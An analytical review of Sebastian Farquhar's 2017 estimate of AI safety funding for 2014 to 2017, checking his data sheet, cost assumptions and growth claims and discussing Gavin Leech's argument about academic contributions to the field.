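# Sebastian Farquhar's 2017 estimate of AI safety funding

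## What the 2017 analysis set out to measure and what it reported

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), by Sebastian Farquhar, then at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in Oxford, estimates how much the AI safety field spent in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and forecasts its spending for 2017. Farquhar put the total at $1.75m for 2014, $3.28m for 2015 and $6.56m for 2016, and he expected $9.09m in 2017. On these figures, spending nearly doubled in 2015 and doubled again in 2016. The 2014 total was very low, about the same as what CEA alone, with 23 staff, expected to spend in 2016 (about £1.33m, or roughly $1.67m at the exchange rate it used), according to its *Fundraising for 2017* (2016).

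Farquhar defined "AI safety" narrowly, counting only the budgets of organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A machine superintelligence would be an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Farquhar excluded mainstream computer science work that might also make AI safer, partly because he had no good way to judge its relevance or find its budgets.

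He also tried to count spending, meaning money used in the year the work is done. Many lists of grants instead record commitments, meaning money that a funder promises in a given year, often for use over several. In 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years for a new AI safety centre at the University of California, Berkeley (Open Philanthropy, 2016). A list of commitments would enter the full sum under 2016. Farquhar's data sheet, the public spreadsheet behind the estimate, has one line per programme and a figure for each year. It lists $0.05m for the Berkeley centre in 2016 and $0.50m in 2017.

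CEA supports the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to help others as much as possible. Farquhar had worked as a management consultant and on the founding team of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours before he joined CEA to set up its Global Priorities Project, according to his CEA profile, *Seb Farquhar*. He later took an Oxford doctorate in machine learning and has worked on DeepMind's safety team since 2022, according to *Sebastian Farquhar*, a page from his Oxford research group, OATML. His 2017 analysis had included an estimate of that team's spending.

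Farquhar chose to measure funding mostly for practical reasons. He thought that the number of people working on AI safety, or the quality of their work, might matter more, but funding was "a little more objective and easier to assess". It also gave some sense of the AI safety community's priorities and where it might have blind spots. That mattered to him because people's impressions of the field's make-up influence what they fund next.

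### The organisations in the count

A handful of organisations account for most of the money:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit in Berkeley that began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. By MIRI's own account, its research from 2013 to 2018 dealt with foundational mathematical problems in making AI systems pursue human interests. It now campaigns for a halt to AI development.
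- The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at Oxford University, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. Its closure came on 16 April 2024, according to the Future of Humanity Institute.
- The Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre (SAIRC) was FHI's centre for policy and strategy, a joint venture with Cambridge. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced a £1m grant for it.
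- The Future of Life Institute (FLI), then based in Boston, ran the grant programme that paid for SAIRC and for most of the university projects in the data sheet.
- The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Farquhar abbreviated to CHCAI, is the Berkeley centre that Open Philanthropy helped to launch. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, was its first leader.
- The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) is a Cambridge centre for the study of AI's opportunities and dangers. It started with £10m from the Leverhulme Trust, according to the University of Cambridge's *The future of intelligence*.
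- The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a non-profit that teaches techniques for clearer thinking. It ran about 60 workshops between 2012 and early 2020, by the account of the Center for Applied Rationality (2025).
- DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI were AI developers with small safety teams. Google owned the first two. OpenAI was a non-profit at the time, but Farquhar put it under industry.

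### The published table

Farquhar sorted the work of these organisations by field. Technical AI safety is research on how to build AI systems that behave as intended. Owain Evans led one such project at Oxford, which aimed to infer people's preferences from their choices. Existing algorithms assumed that people always choose the best means to their ends, and Evans wanted methods that would still work when people plan badly, procrastinate or act on impulse. AI strategy is research on how institutions and society should handle advanced AI. The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016* lists a typical example, a paper by Bostrom on what openness in AI development would mean for possible failures and for races between developers.

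The three smaller fields were ethics, outreach and rationality training. Outreach included FLI's media work and conferences, and a summer programme for school students. Farquhar called these three fields, together with strategy, non-technical work.

He published these figures, in millions of dollars; the last column, which is not his, gives each row's share of the 2016 total:

| Field | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) | Share of 2016 total |
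|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI Safety: Academic | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.22 | 1.48 | 19% |
| Technical AI Safety: Industry | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 | 24% |
| Technical AI Safety: Non-profit | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 | 28% |
| Technical AI Safety Total | 0.95 | 2.35 | 4.66 | 5.66 | 71% |
| AI Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 | 23% |
| AI Ethics | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 3% |
| AI Outreach | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.10 | 3% |
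| Rationality | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | tbd | 1% |
| Grand Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 | 100% |

The row labels are Farquhar's. Two of them, AI Ethics and AI Outreach, appear to be swapped, which the next section covers. Rationality is marked "tbd" because CFAR had not made its 2017 finances public. A chart in the same article shows a higher 2017 total, $10.5m, partly because it includes Farquhar's guess for CFAR.

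Technical work received 54% of the money in 2014 and just over 70% in both 2015 and 2016. Its forecast share was 62%.

### From two organisations to many

In 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the field consisted almost entirely of MIRI and FHI. The data sheet lists $0.95m for MIRI's technical research and $0.80m for FHI's "macrostrategy", the study of which present choices matter most for humanity's long-run future. Farquhar noted that FHI also did a little technical work, and that MIRI paid little attention in its research agenda to deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data and was already behind much of the progress in AI.

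Spending rose by $1.53m in 2015. MIRI's budget grew by $0.70m, and the first safety researchers in industry cost another $0.70m. Farquhar attributed $0.40m of the industry spending to DeepMind and $0.15m each to Google Brain and OpenAI, which was founded that year. The industry figures are rough, because he guessed how much of the researchers' time went on safety after talking to some of them and to people outside the companies. The remaining $0.13m of the increase was SAIRC's first spending.

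In the summer of 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced in *$11M AI safety research program launched* that it had chosen 37 research teams to share about $7m from the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. SAIRC's $0.13m is the only part of this money that the data sheet places in 2015. Farquhar assumed that the other recipients spent nothing that year, because universities usually take months to pass a grant on to the people doing the work. Their grants appear in 2016, when academic technical research went from nothing to $1.22m, the largest single contribution to that year's growth. Of the data sheet's 21 lines of academic technical work, 20 are FLI grants, none with more than $0.13m for the year, and the other is CHAI. Almost all of the 2016 figure therefore depended on one grant programme, and it does not show that universities had begun to pay for this research themselves.

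Industry accounted for the next largest part of the 2016 increase, $0.90m. Estimated spending rose from $0.40m to $1.00m at DeepMind and from $0.15m to $0.45m at OpenAI, and did not change at Google Brain. Farquhar warned against reading too much into this growth. Several researchers had moved to the companies from non-profits and universities, where they had cost much less, so spending could rise without a matching rise in research. Most of DeepMind's new staff had also arrived at the end of the year.

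Farquhar's figures add up to only about a dozen researchers outside the universities. He measured the company teams in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is a year of full-time work by one person or the same amount split among several people. He estimated that DeepMind had three or four FTEs at the end of 2016, based on hearsay about hiring that the company had not confirmed, and that OpenAI and Google Brain had between half an FTE and one and a half. MIRI, the largest research group, had seven research fellows.

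MIRI's share of all spending fell from about 54% in 2014 to half in 2015 and 28% in 2016. These shares come from the table's non-profit row, which covers only MIRI because Farquhar regarded it as the only non-profit doing technical research (the 2016 figure combines a budget of $1.75m with $0.09m from an FLI grant). MIRI's own figure nearly doubled between 2014 and 2016, but spending by everyone else grew almost sixfold, from $0.80m to $4.72m.

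Strategy research spread out much less. The table shows its funding rising from $0.93m in 2015 to $1.50m in 2016, though Farquhar wrote that it grew by only about 20%. FHI and SAIRC together made up $1.20m of the 2016 figure. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small think tank that had worked on AI for some time, had $0.04m, and a new group at Yale on the global politics of AI had $0.02m. Farquhar wrote that most of the newer strategy groups paid low salaries or none.

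Such a table can count the same money twice when there is regranting, in which one organisation passes a donor's money on to another. SAIRC's money came from Musk and Open Philanthropy and went through FLI to FHI in Oxford, so adding up the budgets of both FLI and FHI would count it twice. Farquhar entered SAIRC under FHI alone, and said he might have missed other cases of double counting.

For 2017 he expected new academic centres to drive much of the growth. The forecast is $2.53m above the 2016 total, and five lines of the data sheet rise by $2.50m between them:

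- FHI's work outside SAIRC, from $0.70m to $1.30m
- DeepMind, from $1.00m to $1.50m
- a new programme at Carnegie Mellon University, from nothing to $0.50m
- CHAI, from $0.05m to $0.50m
- CFI, from $0.05m to $0.50m

Small changes elsewhere, including a rise at MIRI and a decline in FLI grant money, roughly cancel out. Three of the five figures are round estimates of $0.5m, each for a centre that had barely opened, and beside the Carnegie Mellon entry Farquhar wrote only "Few details". He called the 2017 data "a very loose guess" and had not asked the centres how fast they could grow. He wrote that total spending would be lower if they were slow to hire. His estimate for CHAI, at least, was cautious. Russell had told Open Philanthropy that with full funding the centre could spend between $1.5m and $2m in its first year, three or four times Farquhar's figure.

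Farquhar thought the end of the FLI projects might help in one way, by freeing researchers who had trained on them to join the larger centres just as those centres were looking for staff. He was less sure about industry, since no company had publicly committed to a bigger safety team.

### Three versions and a funder

CEA dated its article 1 February 2017. Farquhar also posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum and updated that copy on 7 February after comments from Owen Cotton-Barratt, CEA's director of research. The Forum copy is the most useful version because it alone links to the data sheet. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) is a repost dated 20 February on the site of AI Impacts, a forecasting project that the data sheet lists at $0.02m. All three versions give the same yearly totals.

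It is also the only one in which Farquhar thanks FLI for funding the research project that made the work possible. He did not name the project, but it was probably one that Cotton-Barratt led at CEA. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, gives its title as "Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety" and the FLI grant as $119,670. The project aimed to work out which kinds of AI safety research the community should fund, given how little anyone knew about when human-level AI would arrive or what form it would take. The data sheet lists it under AI strategy at $0.04m for each of 2016 and 2017, so if this is the project Farquhar meant, the total includes the cost of making the estimate.

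## How the spending figures were built and where they disagree

Few organisations in Farquhar's count published what they spent on AI safety, so he worked out most of his figures from grant awards, headcounts and conversations. Sorting the lines of the data sheet by the origin of each number gives this breakdown for 2016:

| Origin of the figure | Lines | 2016 ($m) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published budget (MIRI) | 1 | 1.75 | 27% |
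| FLI awards, spread over several years by a fixed schedule | 33 | 1.79 | 27% |
| SAIRC's FLI award, on a schedule of its own | 1 | 0.50 | 8% |
| Company researchers, at $300,000 each | 3 | 1.60 | 24% |
| Conversation or guesswork (FHI and the Yale group) | 2 | 0.72 | 11% |
| New centres (CHAI and CFI) and FLI's own outreach | 4 | 0.18 | 3% |

These amounts are sums of rounded entries, so they total $6.54m rather than the published $6.56m. A 45th line, for the planned programme at Carnegie Mellon, shows no spending for 2016.

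Only Farquhar's figures for MIRI come directly from an organisation's own budget. His figures for 2014 to 2016 match those MIRI (2016) published. For 2017, MIRI expected to need between $2m and $2.2m, and he used the lower figure.

### Turning awards into yearly spending

Farquhar counted spending rather than commitments, which matters most for CHAI. He entered $0.55m for 2016 and 2017 combined, so his table omits about $5m of Open Philanthropy's launch grant. Spread evenly over its five years, the grant would have come to about $1.1m a year, but by the end of 2016 the centre had existed for only about four months. If he had counted the whole commitment in 2016, his total for that year would have been about $12.1m. Open Philanthropy was unsure how fast the centre would grow, and gave it a 50% chance of spending at least $2m a year after two years.

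Farquhar had no accounts for the FLI projects, so he applied the same spending schedule to nearly all of them. He assumed each team spent nothing in 2015, 37% of its award in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the remaining 32% later. He drew the percentages from aggregate data and warned that they would not be right for individual grants.

Stuart Russell's project at Berkeley, which aimed to help AI systems learn what people want by observing them, shows how this works. The Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning* gives the award as $342,727. Of that, 37% is $126,809, which rounds to the data sheet's $0.13m for 2016, and 31% is $106,245, which rounds to its $0.11m for 2017. The remaining $109,673 falls after the period the table covers. The same calculation reproduces smaller entries, such as CFAR's $0.04m for 2016, which is 37% of the $111,757 the Future of Life Institute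 awarded it.

The schedule in effect treats every project as three years long, with roughly equal spending each year from January 2016. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) intended the projects to start a few months earlier. The call for proposals in its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* invited projects of up to three years beginning on 1 September 2015. Farquhar had a good reason to assume a later start, since universities are slow to release money, but some of the work did start in 2015. In its fundraising appeal that December, MIRI (2015) described two FLI-funded projects already under way, and FLI's list of results includes two papers from 2015 by Owain Evans's team at Oxford.

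The schedule fits short projects worst. AI Impacts received $49,310, which Katja Grace, who ran the project, expected to cover one year's work from September 2015 (Grace 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*). About a third of that year fell in 2015 and none of it in 2017, but Farquhar entered nothing for 2015 and $0.02m for each of 2016 and 2017. He did the same with the award for a one-year Cambridge project on AI agents that police other agents. These sums are tiny, and the schedule seems reasonable for the longer projects. Open Philanthropy reviewed the grants after a year and a half and found that many ran for three years at an average of about $60,000 a year. An award of that size would appear in the data sheet as $0.07m for 2016, and nine lines have exactly that figure.

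SAIRC's $1.5m award is the exception to the schedule, which would have given the centre $0.56m in 2016 and $0.47m in 2017. Farquhar instead entered $0.13m for 2015 and $0.50m for each of the following years, which matches steady spending of $0.5m a year from October 2015. He therefore assumed that SAIRC, a university centre, could start spending within months, while the other university teams could not.

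### The price of a company researcher

To turn his estimates of the companies' safety teams into money, Farquhar multiplied the number of FTEs by $300,000 a year, a figure meant to include overheads and computing. Dividing his entries by $300,000 recovers the size of the teams:

| Company | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 1.3 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Google Brain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
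| OpenAI | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total FTEs | 2.3 | 5.3 | 7.0 |

Nearly a quarter of the 2016 total thus depends on the time of about five people. In his data sheet notes, Farquhar counted "LO", probably the researcher Laurent Orseau, and three new hires for DeepMind. For OpenAI he wrote "Maybe PC full, and 50% DA?", which probably refers to Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei.

DeepMind's accounts suggest that $300,000 per person was too low, at least for that company. It spent £104.7m ($137m) on staff and related costs in 2016, according to Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research*. Business Insider reported that DeepMind had around 350 employees that December, which makes about $390,000 each. The company was growing quickly, so its average headcount over the year was probably lower and the cost per person higher. Including all of its £41.1m management fee, which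 covered computer systems, property and other costs, raises the figure to about $545,000 per employee. These are averages over all staff, and a safety researcher might have cost more or less, but the true cost could plausibly have been 30% to 80% above $300,000.

Changing the assumed cost per researcher has a moderate effect on the total. At $150,000, half of Farquhar's figure, spending in 2016 would have been about $5.8m. At $600,000, double his figure, it would have been about $8.2m. The growth rate would hardly change, because the companies accounted for a similar share of spending in 2015 (21%) and 2016 (24%), so both years' totals would shift by similar proportions. At $600,000 per researcher, though, DeepMind would have spent $2.0m in 2016 and overtaken MIRI.

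Two of the industry entries also seem to break the rule about counting money when the work happens. DeepMind's entry of $1.00m for 2016 is enough to employ more than three researchers for the full year, but most of the new staff arrived only at the end of the year. A researcher who starts in December costs about a month's pay that year. If the team had stayed at its 2015 size until then, DeepMind would have spent about $0.40m, and the total for 2016 would fall by $0.60m.

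The other entry is OpenAI's $0.15m for 2015, the cost of half a researcher for a full year. OpenAI was announced on 11 December 2015, according to the press release reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015). Half a researcher from that date to the end of the year would have cost less than $10,000. Some work may have started before the announcement, but probably not enough to account for the difference.

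### Part-time programmes and regranting

For organisations that worked only partly on AI safety, Farquhar estimated the relevant share from their mix of projects but did not record the fractions he used. The figures for CFI give an idea of how large these fractions were. Its £10m from the Leverhulme Trust would come to £1m a year, or about $1.25m, if it was meant to last ten years, as Russell's own money from the trust was. For 2017 Farquhar entered $0.50m for a single CFI programme, on value alignment and policy, which would be about 40% of a year's funding.

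Farquhar warned that he might have counted some regranted money twice, and he seems to have done so with MIRI. He listed MIRI's technical research on two lines, one for its budget and one for its FLI grant, which he put at $0.09m in 2016 and $0.08m in 2017. But MIRI had said that FLI grants would pay for about $100,000 of its 2016 budget, so the budget line already included the grant. The AI Impacts line, which Farquhar listed under MIRI, does not have this problem because MIRI kept that project's money out of its budget.

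MIRI's budget also covered much more than researchers. Of the $1.825m that it planned to spend in 2016, before it lowered the estimate, $850,000 was for research staff, $475,000 for administrators, $250,000 for workshops and $250,000 for general running costs. Farquhar counted the whole budget as technical research, which is consistent with his treatment of the companies, where the cost per researcher includes overheads. On this basis, MIRI's $1.75m for seven technical staff works out at $250,000 each, which makes the two kinds of organisation look more alike than their salaries would suggest.

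### Differences between the article and the data sheet

Someone may have edited the data sheet since February 2017, so a mismatch with the article doesn't prove there was a mistake at the time. Any changes were probably small, because if we exclude CFAR's 2017 entry, the sheet's lines still add up to within $0.02m of the published total for every year.

The published table appears to swap the labels for ethics and outreach. It shows ethics falling from $0.19m in 2016 to $0.16m in 2017, and outreach rising from $0.17m to $1.10m. In the data sheet, the ethics lines total $0.17m in 2016 and $1.10m in 2017, and the outreach lines total $0.18m and $0.16m. The forecast rise comes from the new centres at Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon, which Farquhar classed as ethics. He also wrote that projects focused on outreach "remain small", which fits the data sheet better than the table. The swap does not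 affect the totals, but anyone relying on the table would think Farquhar expected outreach to grow more than sixfold, when he expected it to shrink slightly.

The pie chart's total for 2017 is $10.5m, which is higher than the table's. Adding Farquhar's guess of $1m for CFAR to the table's total gives $10.09m, still about $0.4m short. Farquhar wrote that his forecasts included neither the next round of FLI grants nor a new centre that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was planning, so these do not explain the remaining gap. He may have drawn the chart from an earlier version of the data.

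Farquhar also counted CFAR differently in different years. The $0.04m for 2016 is only the FLI grant for a workshop for AI students, whereas the $1m for 2017 is a guess at the whole organisation's spending. CFAR had not suddenly grown, since by Farquhar's own account it spent $920,000 in 2015, a year in which the data sheet lists it at zero. The 2016 and 2017 charts suggest that total spending grew by 60%. Leaving CFAR out of both years, and using the table's total for 2017, gives 39%. Including all of CFAR in both years, with its 2015 spending used as an estimate for 2016, gives about 36%.

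Farquhar also wrote that more than 50 organisations had explicit AI safety programmes in 2016. The data sheet lists 33 distinct organisations across 45 lines, counting SAIRC separately from FHI and CHAI separately from Berkeley. A reader of the Forum copy asked for a list of the 50. Farquhar may have counted partner institutions on the FLI grants, or groups for which he had no budget.

Farquhar's estimate omits three of FLI's 37 awards. They went to Peter Asaro for work on legal liability for autonomous systems, to Heather Roff for work on human control of AI-driven weapons, and to Moshe Vardi for a meeting on AI and jobs. Farquhar excluded near-term AI policy, which would explain all three omissions. He was not entirely consistent, because he kept a project on the threat that trading algorithms pose to financial markets. Leaving out Vardi's $69,000 award lowered the 2016 total by less than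 $0.03m.

### How much the errors change the totals

Most of these problems have little effect on the size of the field in any one year. They matter more for the claim that spending doubled in 2016, because several of them move money between 2015 and 2016. The table below recalculates both years, first for one change at a time and then for the four timing and double-counting changes together:

| Change | 2015 ($m) | 2016 ($m) | Growth in 2016 |
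|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.28 | 6.56 | 100% |
| Company researchers cost $150,000 | 2.93 | 5.76 | 97% |
| Company researchers cost $600,000 | 3.98 | 8.16 | 105% |
| MIRI's FLI grant counted once | 3.28 | 6.47 | 97% |
| OpenAI counted only from 11 December 2015 | 3.14 | 6.56 | 109% |
| DeepMind's team grows only at the end of 2016 | 3.28 | 5.96 | 82% |
| FLI grants (except SAIRC's) spent evenly over three years from September 2015 | 3.82 | 6.38 | 67% |
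| The last four changes together | 3.65 | 5.70 | 56% |

The start date of the FLI projects makes the most difference. Moving it four months earlier, to September 2015, adds about $0.5m to 2015, when the whole field was spending little more than $3m, and cuts growth in 2016 from 100% to 67%. Spreading the spending evenly from September is an extreme assumption, since many universities were slow, so the actual timing probably fell between the two assumptions. DeepMind's late hires reduce growth further, and this adjustment is more certain because Farquhar reported their timing himself.

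Spending therefore probably grew by between 50% and 90% in 2016, short of doubling. The rise since 2014 is more certain, because even with all four changes, spending more than tripled in two years, from $1.75m to $5.70m.

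## What the count leaves out and how well money measures effort

Farquhar counted a project if it described itself as AI safety work, or if people in the field told him that it was. His article for CEA leaves out near-term AI policy, as well as researchers who worked on verification (proving that a program does what its designers specified), auditing or transparency for reasons other than AI safety. He thought the result was a moderately good picture of the people who saw themselves as working on AI safety. The count depends more on a group's motives than on its research topic, and Farquhar had to infer those motives from what the projects and people in the field said.

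FLI awards account for 34 of the 45 lines in Farquhar's data sheet, so FLI's choice of grantees determined much of what the estimate counted. Among them are Carnegie Mellon's "Explanations for Complex AI Systems", on making AI decisions easier to understand ($0.07m for 2016), another Carnegie Mellon project on verifying AI systems that control physical machines, and a Georgia Tech project on predicting when a neural network will be wrong. A university group that did similar work on a government grant and never mentioned superintelligence would be missing, even if its results were just as useful.

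Farquhar's data sheet has no line for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research group at Cambridge that worked on several existential risks, including AI, although he counted part of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which had a similar mix. CSER's annual budget in 2017 was around £750,000, of which perhaps a bit less than half went on AI risk. That is roughly £350,000, or $0.44m at the exchange rate CEA used in 2016. Adding it would raise the 2017 forecast by only 5%, but the forecast for AI strategy by about 20%. CSER would then be nearly as large as SAIRC, which Farquhar grouped with FHI as the only large strategy centre.

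The omission of CSER looks like an oversight, since Farquhar's rule gives no reason to exclude it and he said he might have missed some organisations. CSER may have been easy to overlook because it had put little of its research online by the end of 2016. The total may also include some of its AI work through SAIRC, the joint venture with Cambridge.

### How a small total became a reason to give

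Donors care about totals like Farquhar's because they indicate neglectedness, or how few resources a problem receives. If hardly anyone works on a problem, the best opportunities are probably still open, so an extra researcher or dollar should achieve more.

In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech wrote that figures like Farquhar's had helped convince him that AI safety was the best thing to work on. He quoted Farquhar's $9.09m, an 80,000 Hours estimate that fewer than 100 people were working on how to make AI safe, and Bostrom's remark that any one of the company buildings along a highway had more resources than humanity was spending on AI safety.

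The $9.09m was a weak number to rely on because it was only Farquhar's rough forecast for 2017, which Leech dated to 2018. Leech kept Farquhar's caveat about verification, auditing and transparency, and argued that such omissions made all the figures too low.

His argument has four steps:

1. The explicit AI safety field is small, even next to a single academic subfield. Leech found 94 people who had posted since late 2018 on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, and knew of 37 among them who worked on it full time. A review of the field's work in 2019 covered about 110 researchers.
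2. Ordinary AI research overlaps with near-term safety. Leech's example is robustness. If random noise can reliably break a system, the system is unsafe, but it is also a poor product, so people with no interest in existential risk work on the problem too.
3. Near-term safety overlaps with long-term safety. Leech needed only a weak version of this claim, that at least some work on current systems will help with aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can do intellectually. Transparency is his best case. It was already a fashionable academic subject, and 6 of 11 proposals for aligning AGI relied on it.
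4. So the problem is less neglected than the quoted figures imply.

Leech also expected universities to do more of this work over time, and perhaps eventually to dwarf the explicit field.

To estimate how much academic work was relevant, he used this formula:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

SR is the safety-relevant share of academic AI research. C is the share of AI research aimed at making systems more capable, and S is the share that deals with near-term safety. CS is the fraction of capabilities research that also helps near-term safety, and SL is the fraction of near-term safety research that also helps long-term safety. Capabilities research therefore counts only to the extent that it helps near-term safety in ways that also help long-term safety. Leech multiplied SR by the number of computer scientists working on AI at universities, which he estimated at 84,000 to 103,000. He then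 discounted the result by 80%, counting five units of adjacent academic work as one unit of explicit work on AGI.

This illustrative example uses inputs that are not Leech's. S is 2%, the share of AI research that the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* classed as safety-related for 2017 to 2022. The values for C (90%), CS (5%) and SL (10%) are guesses. SR is then (0.90 × 0.05 × 0.10) + (0.02 × 0.10), or 0.65%. Applied to 93,500 academics, the midpoint of Leech's range, that gives about 608 people. After the discount, they count as about 122, slightly more than the roughly 110 researchers in the 2019 review.

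The estimate depends heavily on SL, which appears in both terms. If only 1% of near-term safety research carried over, the estimate would fall from 122 to 12. Leech acknowledged that the relevant share would be close to zero if near-term and long-term safety were separate problems. He was confident that academics made a notable contribution but had little confidence in any particular estimate of it. He also tried to err on the low side by leaving out industry, non-technical academics, and prominent university groups such as FHI and CHAI.

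### What the commenters disputed

Most commenters accepted that adjacent work was worth something but disagreed with Leech about how much. One commenter, Buck, thought that alignment "probably requires really focused attention" and that people trying to do something else would rarely solve its core problems. He put about 30% weight on Leech being roughly right, but guessed that the explicit field did around 70% of the work, weighted by value. In the illustrative case, that would mean a discount of about 92%.

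Buck also noticed a tension in Leech's evidence. To check the model, Leech had listed nine useful contributions from academia over about two decades, including inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. But he then named two ideas from the explicit field in 2019 alone that he considered more significant. Leech replied that the nine were only examples he had happened to come across, which is fair, but it means the list does little to support the model.

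Vojta Kovařík, whom Leech had thanked for comments on the post, was unsure how much less useful research is when its authors don't have existential risk in mind. He thought the loss might be only 10%, but would not have been too surprised by 98%. Across that range, the 608 academics in the illustrative case would count as between 12 and 547 explicit researchers. Kovařík did not think a large loss would be a reason to ignore academia, because persuading academics to care about the long-term problem could then achieve a great deal.

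A single discount also hides differences between subjects. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, a set of openly subjective ratings from 2020, gives robustness to unfamiliar inputs 1 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety and 3 out of 10 for neglect in 2020. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of ideal reasoning and decision-making that MIRI worked on, gets 3 for helpfulness and 8 for neglect. If these ratings are right, the area with more people was also the less helpful one, so a headcount would overstate what adjacent work contributes.

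Another commenter, who had worked on bringing AI models into hospital radiology clinics, said that scans unlike a model's training data were a huge problem there and that companies had strong commercial reasons to solve it. That supports Leech's second step. But the same commenter believed that over 90% of explainability research had very little value for understanding how models work inside, and so no relevance to existential safety. This objection is awkward for Leech because explainability is close to his best example.

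Other replies accepted the conclusion but doubted that it should affect anyone's priorities. One commenter compared the argument to saying that animal welfare is not neglected because so many academics study animals. Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, pointed out that nearly every problem benefits from work that people do for other reasons. Biomedical research, for example, probably does more to prevent ageing than the small field devoted to ageing does. AI safety should therefore drop in a ranking of causes only if it gains more from adjacent work than other causes do. Todd thought it probably gains more than climate change does, but perhaps not more than research into which global problems matter most.

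Leech agreed that equal spillovers would leave the ranking unchanged, but argued that the absolute amount of work still mattered to people planning the field, because they needed to know whether thousands of capable researchers were about to join them. Another commenter warned that a large total can hide gaps. If safety requires progress on two problems at once, extra work on one does not make up for neglect of the other.

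Leech thought his argument probably did not change the cause's priority, because even a larger field was still tiny compared with investment in making AI more capable, and very small for the importance of the problem. Farquhar's figures support this. If adjacent academics contributed as much as the whole explicit field, the estimate might double from $9.09m to about $18m, while DeepMind alone spent $137m on staff and related costs in 2016.

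CEA (2020) gave Leech's post a $200 prize, though the judge who wrote the announcement was unsure what to make of its conclusions. Leech later reviewed it himself and wrote, "Overall I think the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound." That seems about right, because he gives a good reason not to read Farquhar's total as everything the world spent on making AI safe, but no reliable way to correct that figure.

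### What a dollar bought

Even within what Farquhar counted, the same money bought very different amounts of work. He warned that if a lightly funded researcher moved from a non-profit to OpenAI, their cost in his model would rise roughly tenfold, but their impact might not. In a footnote, he acknowledged that a researcher might instead be ten times more valuable at DeepMind than elsewhere.

The gap was much smaller at MIRI. The table below sets several costs against the $300,000 a year that Farquhar assumed for a company researcher:

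| What the money covers | Cost per year | $300,000 as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's whole 2016 budget, per research fellow | $250,000 | 1.2 |
| MIRI's planned 2016 spending on research staff, per research fellow | $121,000 | 2.5 |
| A typical three-year FLI project | $60,000 | 5 |
| AI Impacts' one-year grant | $49,310 | 6 |

The last two rows are grants, which may cover more or less than one person's time. A tenfold difference would require someone who cost about $30,000 a year. That figure fits the low-paid strategy researchers Farquhar described better than it fits MIRI's staff.

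Money is a tolerable guide to effort when comparing MIRI with the companies in a single year, since both budget figures include overheads. MIRI had seven fellows, about 1.3 times the companies' 5.3 FTEs, and its budget was about 1.1 times theirs.

Growth in spending is harder to interpret. The $0.90m rise in the companies' spending in 2016 would pay for three researchers. If all three had left jobs like those at MIRI and had not been replaced, their old employers would have saved about $0.36m in staff costs. Total spending would then have risen by $0.54m with no more people working on AI safety. Farquhar did not say exactly how many researchers had made such moves.

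Funding figures probably understate academic effort the most. For nearly all the university projects, Farquhar counted only the FLI grant. His table therefore leaves out any time professors spent on these projects while drawing their normal university salaries, but it includes the full cost of company researchers' time. Academic projects accounted for about a quarter of spending on technical work in 2016, but they could have accounted for well over a quarter of the hours.

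The split between fields has a similar weakness. Outreach received 3% of the 2016 total, but Farquhar noted that FHI and MIRI, whose budgets appear under strategy and technical research, also did a lot of it, and that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was arguably outreach. The 3% reflects how few projects specialised in outreach and is a poor measure of how much effort the field put into it.

### Counting people and papers

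Counting people avoids the problem of unequal salaries, but it still requires deciding which work counts as AI safety. Stephen McAleese (2025), in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, listed organisations and estimated how many people at each worked on AI safety. He included 20 FTEs at the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which Leech had singled out as working on many relevant topics without mentioning AGI or alignment. He also counted 3 FTEs at CSER and 25 at CFI. A CFI employee replied that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was specifically relevant to governing very advanced AI, which would reduce the 25 to about six.

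A university researcher in technical safety raised the opposite problem, arguing that McAleese had only counted people at AI safety organisations and had missed many others who did the same work without the AI safety label. McAleese agreed. Farquhar's rule has both weaknesses, although he tried to count only the relevant part of mixed organisations.

Counts of papers can ignore labels, but their results depend heavily on the definition used. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 English-language articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024 and puts their share of the total at 21%, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. ETO's definition includes algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainability, and the car parts manufacturer Robert Bosch is among the ten companies with the most articles. Most of this research would fall outside Farquhar's definition, and much of it has little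 to do with superintelligence.

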